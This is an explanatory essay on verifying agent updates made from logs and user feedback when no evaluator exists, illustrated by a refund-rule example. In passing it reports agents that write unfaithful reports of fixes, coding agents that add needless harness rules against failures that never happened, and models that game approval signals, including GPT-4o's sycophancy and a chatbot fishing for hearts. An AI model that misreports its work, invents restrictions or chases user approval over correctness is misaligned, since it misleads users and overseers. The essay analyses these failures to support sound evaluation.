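# Why it is hard to verify agents that learn from logs and user feedback

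## What is log-and-feedback learning, and what would it take to verify an update?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it calls a tool, such as a search engine or an order database, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. Businesses already use agents to help with customer care, prepare insurance approvals and sort software incidents. Owners keep changing their agents after deployment, usually without retraining the model. A developer, or a second agent that writes code, reads user complaints and records of the agent's past work, decides what went wrong, and edits the agent's instructions, tools or stored notes.

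Log-and-feedback learning means using logs and user feedback to improve an agent when no benchmark or other scoring procedure exists for its work. An edit made this way may well fix the case that prompted it, but nobody can check whether it has broken other cases.

### The agent and its records

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao et al., 2026) treats an agent as two coupled parts, a model and a harness. The harness is everything around the model that shapes its behaviour: instructions, tools, the code that decides when to continue or stop, configuration, and rules for what to remember. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan et al., 2026) lists seven functions of a harness, including running the loop of model calls, condensing long histories and enforcing permissions. Nearly all of this is text or code that a person or a coding agent can edit, and the edited version then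 governs what the agent does next.

Memory is the text or records that an agent keeps from earlier tasks and reads in later ones. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes how commercial coding agents such as Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor already keep facts about a project or a user's preferences from one session to the next. Gemini CLI drafts memory entries and reusable procedures from past sessions and holds them until a person approves them. An update is any lasting change to the harness, the memory or the model that affects later tasks.

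Updates are based on logs and user feedback. A log records the request, the agent's steps, the tool results and the reply from one run. User feedback is what users say or do about a result, including complaints, thanks, ratings, repeated requests and silence. Neither is a judgement of whether the agent succeeded, which requires an evaluator. An evaluator is any procedure that can determine success or failure for a given case, such as a test suite, an answer key or an expert with a checklist. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an evaluator for each.

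Benchmarks are less common in practice than the research literature might suggest. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had agents in service or in pilot use. Of these teams, 75% had no formal benchmark and relied instead on expert feedback or on A/B tests, which send different users to different versions and compare the results. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products, and about a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria. Both samples are small, and Pan and colleagues warn that theirs leans towards their own professional networks, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

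*Exo* (Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the difficulty of building benchmarks and keeping them current. Building one means collecting representative tasks, writing down the right outcome for each, and reproducing the environment in which the agent acts. The benchmark then becomes outdated as services, interfaces and user requirements change.

### One turn of the loop

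Logs can help developers locate the failures behind user complaints. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Research, a system that sends several agents to search in parallel and combines their findings. Users reported that the system missed information that was easy to find, but the team couldn't tell whether the cause was bad search queries, a poor choice of sources or failing tools. The team could locate and address the failures only after it added tracing, a detailed logging of live runs.

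In log-and-feedback learning, when a user complains, a coding agent opens the log of the run behind the complaint, looks for the step where things went wrong, and proposes a cause. It then writes a change meant to remove that cause, such as a new sentence in the instructions, a repaired tool, or an extra entry in memory. Some changes need a person's approval and others don't. Once in place, the change applies to every task that loads the edited component.

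Zhou and colleagues write this step as U(A, τ, f), where A is the agent's current configuration, τ is the record of a run, f is the feedback on that run, and U is the update mechanism. The result is a candidate configuration that either replaces A or is discarded. The evidence for the update, τ and f, comes from work A has already done, but a replacement will act on future work, and there may be thousands of times more of it.

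The proposed cause is also only a guess. An error message can point to a symptom when the fault lies several steps earlier, and a coding agent can diagnose a fault that isn't there. Zhou and colleagues cite an experiment, *Phantom Guardrails*, in which nonexistent failures led to persistent harness rules in 15 of 60 runs. Waiting for more cases before adopting a change helps, because it is easier to tell a recurring fault from a one-off. Without an evaluator, though, the extra cases provide more logs and complaints but no scores.

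### The same loop with a benchmark

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does have scores. A coding agent rewrites the harness around a fixed model, and it can read the source code, logs and scores of every earlier attempt. The system checks that each new harness has a valid interface, then runs the valid ones on a set of search tasks and scores them. A typical search evaluates roughly 60 harnesses over 20 rounds. The coding agent never sees the final test tasks.

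Their results give a good reason to read logs. On a text-classification problem, the median candidate reached 34.6% accuracy when the coding agent saw only earlier code and scores, and 50.0% when it could also read the full logs. In every condition, though, it was still the scores that separated good candidates from bad ones. After a run of regressions, the coding agent moved towards safer edits, which it could do only because the regressions showed up in its scores.

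*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) shows explicitly how verifying an update depends on an evaluator. Each edit comes with a written entry that lists the evidence of failure, the inferred cause, the fix, the cases the edit should repair and the cases it puts at risk. The system then confirms or reverts the edit based on the next scored round. A team without an evaluator could still write these entries, and doing so would probably be worthwhile, but without a scored round its predictions about which cases are at risk would go untested.

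Most published methods assume that such scores are available. Zhou and colleagues classified 108 methods for self-updating coding agents by the evidence they use to build or select an update. Ninety-nine use execution outcomes such as test results, and five use human judgements such as review comments or corrections. Execution outcomes are unusually easy to get in software. Support tickets, for example, have no equivalent of checking whether code compiles.

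### Recoveries, regressions and a refund rule

After an update, the agent may still succeed at a case, still fail at it, go from failure to success (a recovery), or go from success to failure (a regression). A silent regression is a regression that no test, alarm or user report reveals.

Suppose a shop's support agent handles 1,000 tickets a week and resolves 800 of them correctly. A customer complains that her parcel came late and the agent only apologized. A coding agent reads the log, finds that the instructions don't mention late deliveries, and adds a rule: "refund any order that arrives late". If the support agent had handled the same 1,000 tickets with the new rule, the outcomes would have compared as follows:

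| | Succeeds with the rule | Fails with the rule | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without the rule | 760 (no change) | 40 (regressions) | 800 |
| Failed without the rule | 30 (recoveries) | 170 (no change) | 200 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

The 30 recoveries are customers who, like the one who complained, were owed a refund and now get it. The 40 regressions are customers who were not owed a refund under the shop's policy. Some had given a wrong address, some had already accepted a replacement, and some had only asked where the parcel was. The agent used to handle these tickets correctly but now issues refunds, so correct resolutions have fallen from 800 to 790. People who receive an undeserved refund rarely write in to object, so nobody reports any of the 40. The update looks like a success to the shop because the complaint about late parcels has gone and the refunded customers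 are content.

Zhou and colleagues define an acquisition rate and a regression rate, here 3% and 4%, and recommend reporting both because gains can offset losses in an average. If the rule had recovered 60 tickets instead of 30, the total would have risen to 820, but the same 40 customers would still have received the wrong answer.

Filling in the table is routine when the same cases can be scored under both versions. *SEAGym* (2026) saves a snapshot of an agent after its updates and runs each snapshot on the same 80 tasks, which shows which tasks each update gained and lost. The agent began to pass several tasks it had previously failed as it acquired new checks and clean-up rules. One update also caused a collapse, mainly because the agent stopped following the message order that its software framework required, and one of the affected tasks still failed after that error was fixed. The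 shop can't fill in its own table because it has no way to score 1,000 tickets under both versions.

### What verification would need

To verify the refund rule, the shop would have to run the same cases with and without it. Comparing this week's tickets with last week's isn't enough, because a postal strike or a sale changes the mix of tickets. An improvement when the updated agent retries a ticket isn't enough either, because a language model's behaviour varies between runs and a second try sometimes succeeds by luck. Zhou and colleagues ask for a matched frozen agent, which is a copy that gets the same observations, tools, budget and chances to repair its work, but does not keep the update.

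The shop would also need an evaluator for each of those cases, including the hundreds that nobody complained about. Wei and colleagues add that the update must not be able to edit this evaluator, since a change could otherwise raise the score by altering how it is calculated.

The cases used to verify an update would also have to represent future use, which is hard to achieve. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) notes that a team maintaining a deployed agent receives failure reports in batches, and that one week's batch differs from the last in distribution and often in kind. Cases that helped to write the update are also unsuitable, because the update is fitted to them.

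Given all of this, how many cases are enough? Wei and colleagues derive a sufficient condition. Suppose a team tries at most K candidate edits in each of T rounds, and in each round runs the old and new agents on m fresh, independent cases. Let D be the new agent's failure rate minus the old one's, so that a negative D is good. If the team accepts an edit only when

D + √(2 ln(KT/δ) / m) < 0,

then with probability at least 1 − δ every accepted edit really does lower the failure rate on the kind of cases sampled. Take the easiest setting, with one candidate, one round and δ at 5%. An observed gain of one percentage point then passes only if m is about 60,000, which is more than a year of the shop's tickets.

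That formula is deliberately cautious because it assumes that results vary as much as possible. In the refund example, only 7% of tickets change outcome, and an ordinary one-sided paired test at the 5% level could detect a one-point loss with roughly 1,900 tickets, still nearly twice what the shop sees in a week. So even with a perfect evaluator, the shop could not be sure from one week's tickets whether the rule does net harm in general, although the 40 wrong refunds would be easy to see.

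An imperfect evaluator makes the requirement even stricter. If its error can reach η for each version, Wei and colleagues add 2η to the left-hand side, so a possible error of half a percentage point per version could account for all of a one-point gain.

The same paper distinguishes self-evolution, the process of revising an agent from its own experience, from self-improvement, a gain that a comparison has established. Log-and-feedback learning is a form of self-evolution, but we don't know whether it achieves self-improvement until someone makes the comparison.

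### Why a rerun or a passing test falls short

The natural check after an edit is to rerun the complaint case. If the agent now refunds the customer with the late parcel, the fix has worked at least once. But because that case failed before the update, it can only fall in the bottom row of the table, as a recovery or a persistent failure, even if the new rule causes regressions elsewhere. Rerunning all 200 failed tickets would not reveal those regressions either. They occur only in cases that used to succeed, and people who start from complaints have little reason to check those.

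Software tests have a different limitation. Suppose the coding agent also builds the shop a refund tool and writes tests for it. The tests check that the tool pays the right amount to the right card and rejects a negative sum. They all pass because the tool works correctly, but they don't test which customers the agent will now decide to refund. The rule itself is a line of English in the instructions, so there may be no code to test.

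Zhou and colleagues distinguish the artefact that an agent or developer produces from the changed agent that then uses it. They write that a successful check of a patch "does not establish" that later performance has improved, because a valid patch can still leave behind an overgeneralised memory or a harness rule that harms later tasks. *Harness-R1* (2026), which trains a model to edit other agents' harnesses, applies the same principle. It requires a valid, well-formed patch, but rewards an edit only for how the target agent performs when run again with the patch installed. According to Zhou and colleagues, the rerun includes cases the agent had already solved, so that regressions count against the edit.

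Exo, the system that Krentsel and colleagues built, has both kinds of check. It lets an agent rewrite its own harness in the middle of a task, and a protected component called the guardian decides whether the new version may take over. By default the guardian checks that the code builds, which guards against an edit that leaves the agent unable to start and so unable to repair itself. Krentsel and colleagues say that their protections do not by themselves guarantee better behaviour. To show that the self-edits were worthwhile, they used held-out tasks from graded benchmarks to compare the agent with a copy that had the same starting harness but could not edit it. On one of these benchmarks, AppWorld, the self-editing agent matched the copy's 96.9% pass rate at 61% lower cost.

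## What can user feedback reveal about success?

An owner with no graded tasks still gets feedback from some of the agent's users. A user can give an explicit rating, such as a thumbs-up or a score, or a correction that explains what was wrong, such as "I asked for a size 9". Everything else, from thanks to silence, is an implicit reaction.

An owner can learn more from some kinds of feedback than from others. If a customer whose parcel is late clicks thumbs-down, the shop learns that she is unhappy but not why. If she writes "you should have refunded me", it learns what she wanted but still has to check whether its policy entitles her to a refund. If she leaves without comment, she may have given up or got what she needed.

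*TRACE* (2026), a method for revising an agent's context from its logs, gives a weight of 1.0 to signs of trouble it considers explicit, including thumbs-down ratings, failed tool calls and abruptly ended sessions. Signs that depend on interpretation, such as a rephrased question or a sudden change of topic, get 0.8 or 0.5. Sessions with an explicit sign or a high enough score are then diagnosed. Every sign on its list indicates dissatisfaction or visible error, so a session with a mistaken refund that pleases the customer would probably never be diagnosed.

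User feedback is an unreliable measure of success because most users say nothing, those who respond are not typical, and users can't report a failure they can't see.

### Most users say nothing

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) measured how often professional developers at Google rated an AI coding assistant. Over nine weeks in spring 2025, 372 developers had about 6,300 conversations with it, totaling about 36,000 turns. They gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 turns (0.6%), and 2% of conversations included a rating. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an even lower rate for Meta's chatbot, with about 0.1% of its messages receiving a heart reaction.

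If the shop's customers rated 2% of their conversations, 1,000 tickets would yield 20 ratings. About one of those would come from the 40 wrong refunds, and it would probably be a thumbs-up.

Owners can find more feedback by reading what users write next. Nam and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of each follow-up message. It found negative sentiment in about 7% of all turns and positive sentiment in about 1%, together more than 13 times the share that users rated. The model's labels matched those of human readers on 75% of a checked sample, so they are a reasonable way to find conversations worth reading. But most of the remaining turns were neutral follow-ups, which may come from developers who are satisfied, resigned or yet to try the code.

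### The users who respond are not typical

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* that the people who leave feedback are not a random sample, because whether someone leaves feedback depends on the quality it is supposed to measure. A customer with a problem, for example, has an extra reason to click. The silence of other users therefore matters more than it would if the sample were random.

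Suppose the shop's agent handles 800 of 1,000 tickets correctly and every rating is accurate. If 1% of the well-served customers and 10% of the badly served ones leave a rating, the shop receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. It would calculate a success rate of 29% when the true rate is 80%.

The shop can't detect the error from the counts either. It would also see 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down if the agent had handled only 286 tickets correctly and 2.8% of all customers had left a rating. To tell the two situations apart, the shop needs information about who responds, which the ratings don't contain.

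Morandi and Viswanathan tested a statistical correction for this bias. Their method groups conversations by topic, estimates quality within each group, and weights the groups by their share of all traffic instead of their share of the ratings. They used public data, with GPT-4 scores standing in for true quality and simulated users leaving sparse, biased feedback. The raw average missed the true value by 25 to 43 percentage points. The correction missed by 4 to 13 points when it started with rough assumptions about how often each kind of rating arrives, and by 22 to 33 points without them. They also cite a live system with an apparent quality of 34% and a true quality of 83%, but their source is an earlier filing on their own method.

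Even a perfect correction of this kind would recover only user satisfaction, because Morandi and Viswanathan define a good interaction as one that a human would rate satisfactory. Under that definition, an interaction counts as a success if the customer is happy with a wrong refund.

Positive reactions are biased too. Heart reactions on Meta's chatbot cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and users often leave one as a friendly way to end a chat. Han and colleagues also found that users seldom react positively to a refusal, even when refusing is right. A support agent has to refuse some requests, so an owner who compares topics or versions by user reactions may penalize the agent for following the policy.

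### Users cannot report what they cannot see

Software developers can discover failures more easily than most users because they can run the result. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, the most common type of user meticulously corrected the agent's output. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user whose agent reported fixing a display error. The user rebuilt the program, tried it again, and replied that it was still broken. Another user learned from the project's automated build that a supposed repair had failed.

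Those users knew of the failure only because they could check. Even then, tone would have been an unreliable sign of failure, because in the paper's sample of messages from such disputes, 40% expressed dissatisfaction and 51% were neutral.

A customer of the shop can see whether a refund arrived but usually not whether the policy allowed it. Someone who asks a support agent to change a delivery address sees a confirmation message, not the entry in the order database. Nam and colleagues make the same point about their own measure, noting that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a plausible one that is subtly wrong. More feedback from the same people wouldn't supply the missing information.

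### How thanks can rise while success stays the same

To see how this affects an update, suppose that the shop's agent succeeds at 80% of its tickets, and that customers thank it after 60% of successes and 40% of failures. Then an update makes the agent's failures sound better, without changing how many there are, and customers start thanking it after 60% of failures too. For 1,000 tickets the figures are:

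| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks after the 800 successes | 480 | 480 |
| Thanks after the 200 failures | 80 | 120 |
| Total thanks | 560 (56%) | 600 (60%) |
| Failures among thanked results | 14% | 20% |

The overall rate of thanks rises by four percentage points, but the agent succeeds no more often than before. The rise is large for this example, because if customers had kept their original habits, the agent would have had to succeed at all 1,000 tickets to collect 600 thanks.

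In general, if s is the success rate, a the rate of thanks after a success and b the rate after a failure, the overall rate of thanks is

T = s·a + (1 − s)·b.

An owner who sees only T can't tell which of the three quantities has changed. Before the update, thanks were weak evidence of success, because 14% of thanked results were failures, compared with 27% of the others. Once a and b are equal, the failure share is 20% in both groups, so a thank-you no longer helps the owner judge whether the agent handled the ticket correctly. The success rate could then fall to 50% and thanks would stay at 60%.

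The shop could estimate a and b by having an expert check a random sample of tickets. It would need a new sample after each update, though, since the update may have changed how customers respond to failure.

Han and colleagues saw something similar when Meta trained a chatbot to earn more heart reactions. They trained a model to predict which responses would get a heart, then rewarded the chatbot for responses that the model rated as likely to get one. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the strongest reward for hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline, but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Those scores came from models trained on experts' judgements, so they measure success only indirectly, but the experts had no reason to share the users' taste for warmth. When the reward for hearts was too strong, the chatbot also learned to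 end responses with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!".

Users may also like responses that are bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found that conversations with the potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. This is only a correlation, because the ratings cover whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different response.

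### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered this problem publicly when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how the model used memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so they probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy.

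OpenAI's offline tests of the combined update generally looked good, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

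OpenAI began the rollout on April 24 and finished it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test could not have served as an independent check on the new reward. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval, and its A/B tests also measure approval, through thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The testers' impressions were the only evidence in the review from people who were looking for something other than users' approval.

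OpenAI made this update by changing the model's weights through reinforcement learning, not by editing the harness, although its first emergency repair was a harness edit. Its explanation is the company's own early assessment and doesn't isolate how much the thumbs signal contributed. The way OpenAI approved the update is still relevant to harness edits, because a shop that judges a new instruction by its customers' ratings relies on the same kind of evidence.

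In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that users grow tired of, but it would help much less with a wrong account entry that they never discover.

### An agent that trains on its users' reactions

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) tested what happens when an agent keeps learning from reactions for weeks. The agents were small Qwen3 language models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters. Each agent attempted 30 tasks a day. At night, a program trained a small set of added weights on the attempts accepted by a judge (whatever procedure decided which attempts were worth learning from). Kongsilp simulated 127 of these "lives", most lasting 14 days and a few lasting a full year.

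The first experiments took place in WebShop, a simulated online store, with a simulated user who knew whether the agent had bought the right thing. Kongsilp compared five arrangements and scored each agent out of 100 on shopping tasks that it never trained on:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | the benchmark's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | the simulated user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
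| Agent alone | the agent's review of its own attempt | 27 |
| Agent and user | the same review, with the user's words added | 23 |
| None | no training | 14 |

Agents that judged themselves learned quickly and then lost most of what they had learned. Those that worked alone averaged 55 on day 7 and about half that a week later. Five agents that also saw the user's words ran for a year. Their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5, while an agent that trained on true outcomes ended at 61. Three other designs for the trainable weights didn't prevent the decline.

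Kongsilp then built a separate model to classify the user's reaction. The agent's training could not alter this classifier, which did not take the agent's work as input. The first version did moderately well when the simulated users reacted plainly to the outcome, with an average of 40 on day 14. The next experiment used a second version of the classifier and more lifelike users, who were sometimes vague, silent or polite about a failure.

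Three of the five lives in that experiment fell to scores between 0 and 3 after a single night. The agent in each had trained on one to three attempts that the classifier had wrongly accepted. In one such attempt, a user asked for loafers in a certain size and the agent bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the classifier gave this reaction the top score.

The third version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8%. For two weeks, four of five lives scored 53 to 60, close to the true-outcome agents' 63. The fifth collapsed after one misread farewell. By day 60, the four had declined to between 9 and 22, although few of their training examples were failures. They had found only about two acceptable attempts a day because clear approval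 was rare. Kongsilp suspects that this scarcity contributed to the decline but did not establish the cause.

#### Sincere thanks for failed tasks

All of these users could see the outcome, but in a further experiment on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customers saw only the conversation. The agent changes bookings and orders in a database, and the benchmark checks the database's final state. Customers often thanked the agent sincerely after it had used the wrong payment method or broken a rule. The classifier identified their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures.

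The agents failed at most tasks from the start, which pushes that share up. The larger model solved only 23% of the exam tasks before training, and a stronger agent would have fewer failures for customers to approve of. In a test before training, though, the classifier found approval after 30% of failed airline tasks and only 6% of successful ones. Some of those successes required the agent to refuse a request, which may be why so few customers sounded pleased.

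After 30 days of training on these reactions, the larger model's score fell from 23% to 4%. Training on the true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%. With only three lives in each group, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance. There was no untrained comparison group. The clearest contrast was on airline tasks, where agents trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and those trained on reactions at 2%.

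#### How far the results carry over

Across the 97 two-week WebShop lives in which the agent learned anything, agents with a larger share of failures among their training examples tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). Kongsilp calls this relationship partly circular, since an agent that has already collapsed can only produce more failures. Excluding the agents that trained on true outcomes weakens the correlation to −0.61.

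The first night gives cleaner evidence because the agents start out equal. Of the 20 WebShop lives that used a reaction classifier, seven included a failure in the first night's training, and six of those seven ended between 0 and 3. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or higher, and the one that didn't was an agent that never trained.

These figures may not apply directly to a deployed agent, for several reasons. The models were very small, no real people took part as users, and Kongsilp designed the simulated WebShop users. He also built the third classifier after seeing how the second had failed, and its labelling guide included an example very close to the loafers case. In WebShop, the agents mostly learned just to complete a purchase.

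The sudden collapses seen when training weights may not occur when a coding agent edits a harness. One bad example could dominate a night's training, whereas a coding agent that draws a bad lesson may add one faulty sentence to a long set of instructions, and someone can delete it. But the τ²-bench agents went wrong before any training took place, when the system chose which conversations to learn from. A coding agent that copies successful habits from conversations with grateful customers would make the same mistake.

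### Feedback from someone who knows the answer

Users' stated corrections have proved more informative than their thanks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in 2,000 model responses and asked other models to improve them, with and without simulated user feedback. One planted error removed the condition from a database command, so that it deleted every user instead of only the inactive ones. The larger model repaired 95.6% of the responses with feedback and 86.3% without it, while the smaller model repaired 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. In 1,000 real conversations, feedback raised the share of resolved complaints from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

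The figures for real conversations are less certain because a model labeled whether each revision had addressed the complaint, and its labels agreed only weakly with those of human annotators.

Earlier results were less encouraging. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that training on the content of implicit feedback helped with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute some of these weaker results to the model-based judges researchers used to compare answers, which often picked a response that had left the user's problem unsolved.

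Their experiments show that corrections help an agent recover from the response the user complained about, but an update also affects everyone else. The team used a model to judge whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users with the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given a good correction for that conversation, but making every pasta recipe vegan would be wrong for most other users.

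*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) provides the strongest apparent evidence that deployment feedback is enough. After each task, the agent added short written rules to a memory, while the model's weights stayed unchanged. It attempted each of 97 banking tasks four times. The tasks came from τ-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark in Kongsilp's last experiment. The comparison agent could search the same set of about 700 policy documents but kept nothing between attempts.

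With Mistral Large as the model, the baseline agent succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. An agent that learned only whether each attempt had succeeded reached 10.3%, and one that also received corrections reached 17.0%. The agent that received corrections solved 22 of the 84 tasks that the baseline agent never solved. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5, corrections raised the success rate from 24.8% to 39.7%.

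The verdict came from the benchmark's evaluator, which compared the final database with the correct one. The correction was the verified sequence of actions for the task, and the agent also received a comparison between that sequence and its own actions. None of this feedback depended on users' opinions. Tablan and colleagues say that both signals were perfectly reliable, that real feedback may be late, missing or wrong, and that they did not study such noise. Their result therefore supports learning from reliable verdicts and expert corrections, and it doesn't conflict with Kongsilp's finding about customers who could not see the database.

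The tasks were also repeats, so the experiment measures whether an agent handles a recurring situation better the next time. The rules also helped a model that hadn't built them, as Mistral Large rose from 6.4% to 28.9% when it read Claude Sonnet 5's memory. Success didn't always last. When Mistral Large received corrections, it solved a task again on the next attempt only 65% of the time, compared with 88% when it learned from verdicts alone. Each condition ran once, and the three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

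Tablan and colleagues compare their corrections to a resolved ticket, an expert review or a policy ruling. The shop might get something similar when a supervisor reverses a wrong refund and records what the agent should have done. Such a correction would be far better evidence than a customer's thanks, but the shop would have it only for tickets a supervisor happened to review.

Kongsilp proposes also using what users do later as evidence. A returned item or a cancelled booking can expose a failure that the user couldn't see at the time, and neither depends on how polite the user is. This evidence arrives late, and he has not tested whether an agent can learn from it over long periods. It also wouldn't reveal the shop's 40 wrong refunds, since those customers have no reason to send the money back.

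### When the agent supplies its own feedback

If users can't see the outcome and no expert has time to look, an owner might ask the agent whether it succeeded. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVO-HARNESS*, tested this with harness edits, which makes their experiment closer to log-and-feedback learning than the weight training above. Their system turns the record of each failed task into written guidance for later tasks, while the model stays fixed. They varied only the feedback that the system learned from, using Claude Opus 4.6 on CL-Bench, a set of 1,899 reasoning tasks, and SWE-bench Lite, which contains 300 software repairs:

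| Feedback for the harness edits | CL-Bench | SWE-bench Lite |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 29.5% | 63.7% |
| The model's own judgement | 28.0% | 61.7% |
| Success or failure from the environment | 29.9% | 67.3% |
| Error messages and test results as well | 34.0% | 67.0% |

Edits based on the model's own judgement left the agent slightly worse than no edits. The agent solved about 30 fewer tasks on CL-Bench and six fewer on SWE-bench Lite. These losses are far smaller than the collapses in Kongsilp's simulations, but they occurred on both benchmarks. Feedback from tests and other outside checks improved the agent, although a verdict alone barely helped on CL-Bench.

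The system's design suggests how self-judgement could do harm. The system proposes new guidance only after an apparent failure, so if the model wrongly labels its work a success, it proposes nothing. If it wrongly labels its work a failure, it can add guidance against a correct way of working. An owner with only the model's own verdicts would have missed both mistakes.

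## Why can old logs not show how the changed agent would have done?

The shop logs every ticket, including those no customer commented on. If last month's logs could show how the agent would have handled the same tickets under the refund rule, the shop wouldn't have to wait for new complaints. But the logs record only the results of what the old agent did. Once the changed agent does something different, the later tool results and customer replies in the log come from a run that would not have happened.

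### Where the two runs part

In one of the 40 tickets on which the rule causes a wrong refund, a customer writes that his parcel came four days late. The old agent opens the order and sees the promised and actual delivery dates. It then opens the courier's record, which shows that the customer had typed the wrong house number. The agent explains this, and he replies, "My mistake, thanks."

With the new rule in its instructions, the agent opens the order and gets the same result as the old agent did. At the second step, it calls the refund tool instead of opening the courier's record. The log contains the courier's record but no result from the refund tool, because the old agent never called that tool. The customer's logged reply is to an explanation the new agent would not have given him. He might instead have thanked the agent for the money or asked why he was getting it.

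*CHILL-Harness* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats choices like this in terms of potential outcomes. Each way of continuing a run has its own result, but the run shows only the result of the one the agent took, and the other results are counterfactual.

Someone who knows the shop's refund policy can still tell from this log that a refund would have been wrong, whatever happened next, because the courier's record shows that the customer was at fault. But the record is in the log only because the old agent looked it up. If the agent had apologized straight away, the log would contain nothing to judge the refund by.

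### Reweighting the old runs

Off-policy evaluation is the estimation of a new policy's value from data that an old policy produced. A policy in this sense is the set of probabilities with which an agent chooses its next action, given everything it has seen so far. The usual starting point is an importance-weighted average:

V = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Rᵢ, where wᵢ = ∏ₜ q(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ) / p(aᵢₜ | hᵢₜ).

V is the estimated value of the new agent, here its success rate. The log contains n runs, and Rᵢ is 1 if run i succeeded and 0 if it failed. At step t of that run, hᵢₜ is everything the agent had seen so far and aᵢₜ is the action it took. Given hᵢₜ, the old agent had probability p of taking that action, and the new agent has probability q. The run's weight, wᵢ, is the product of q/p over all its steps.

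A run therefore counts for more if the new agent would produce it more often than the old one. The environment cancels out of the ratio, as Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. The order database answers a query the same way whichever agent sends it, so only the agents' probabilities remain.

Suppose each late-parcel ticket needs a single decision, and the old agent chose at random, refunding 10% of customers and giving the rest an explanation. In 100 logged tickets, it gave 10 refunds, 4 of them correctly, and 90 explanations, 63 of them correctly. The new agent would refund 90% of customers and give 10% an explanation. Each logged refund therefore has a weight of 9 and each explanation a weight of 1/9, so the new agent's estimated success rate is (4 × 9 + 63 × 1/9) / 100, or 43%, compared with the old agent's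 67%. The estimate depends mostly on the ten refunded tickets, and one more correct refund among them would have raised it by nine percentage points.

Much of the early work dealt with single decisions like this one, although Precup, Sutton and Singh applied importance weights to sequences of decisions in 2000. In 2011, Li and colleagues tested news recommenders by replaying logged choices in a contextual bandit setting, where a system makes one choice per visitor and sees only that choice's result. Bottou and colleagues used advertising as their example in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2013). Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *AGENT-RISK* that the replay and weighting methods in the 2011 and 2013 papers rely on randomized logging, in which the system deliberately makes some choices at random. Their own agent logs had no such randomization, and a shop would rarely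 have a reason to add it.

### What the estimate requires

The formula requires a result for every logged run, and an owner without an evaluator doesn't have those results. The shop could use customers' thanks as R, but it would then be estimating how often customers would thank the new agent.

Reweighting old logs to estimate how the changed agent would have done also requires the probability of each action under the old agent. A system that chooses at random can record these probabilities, but an agent's logs often lack them. Liu and colleagues treat them as unknown because logs may mix several models, prompts and versions of an agent. Even when the probabilities are known, they can be small, because an action may be a whole message and neither version of the agent is likely to produce any particular wording of, for example, an apology.

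The overlap condition is the hardest to meet. It requires the old agent to have had a nonzero chance of taking every action the new agent might take in the same situation. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) explains that if the old agent never takes an action in some situation, collecting more runs from it does not guarantee that the estimate approaches the true value.

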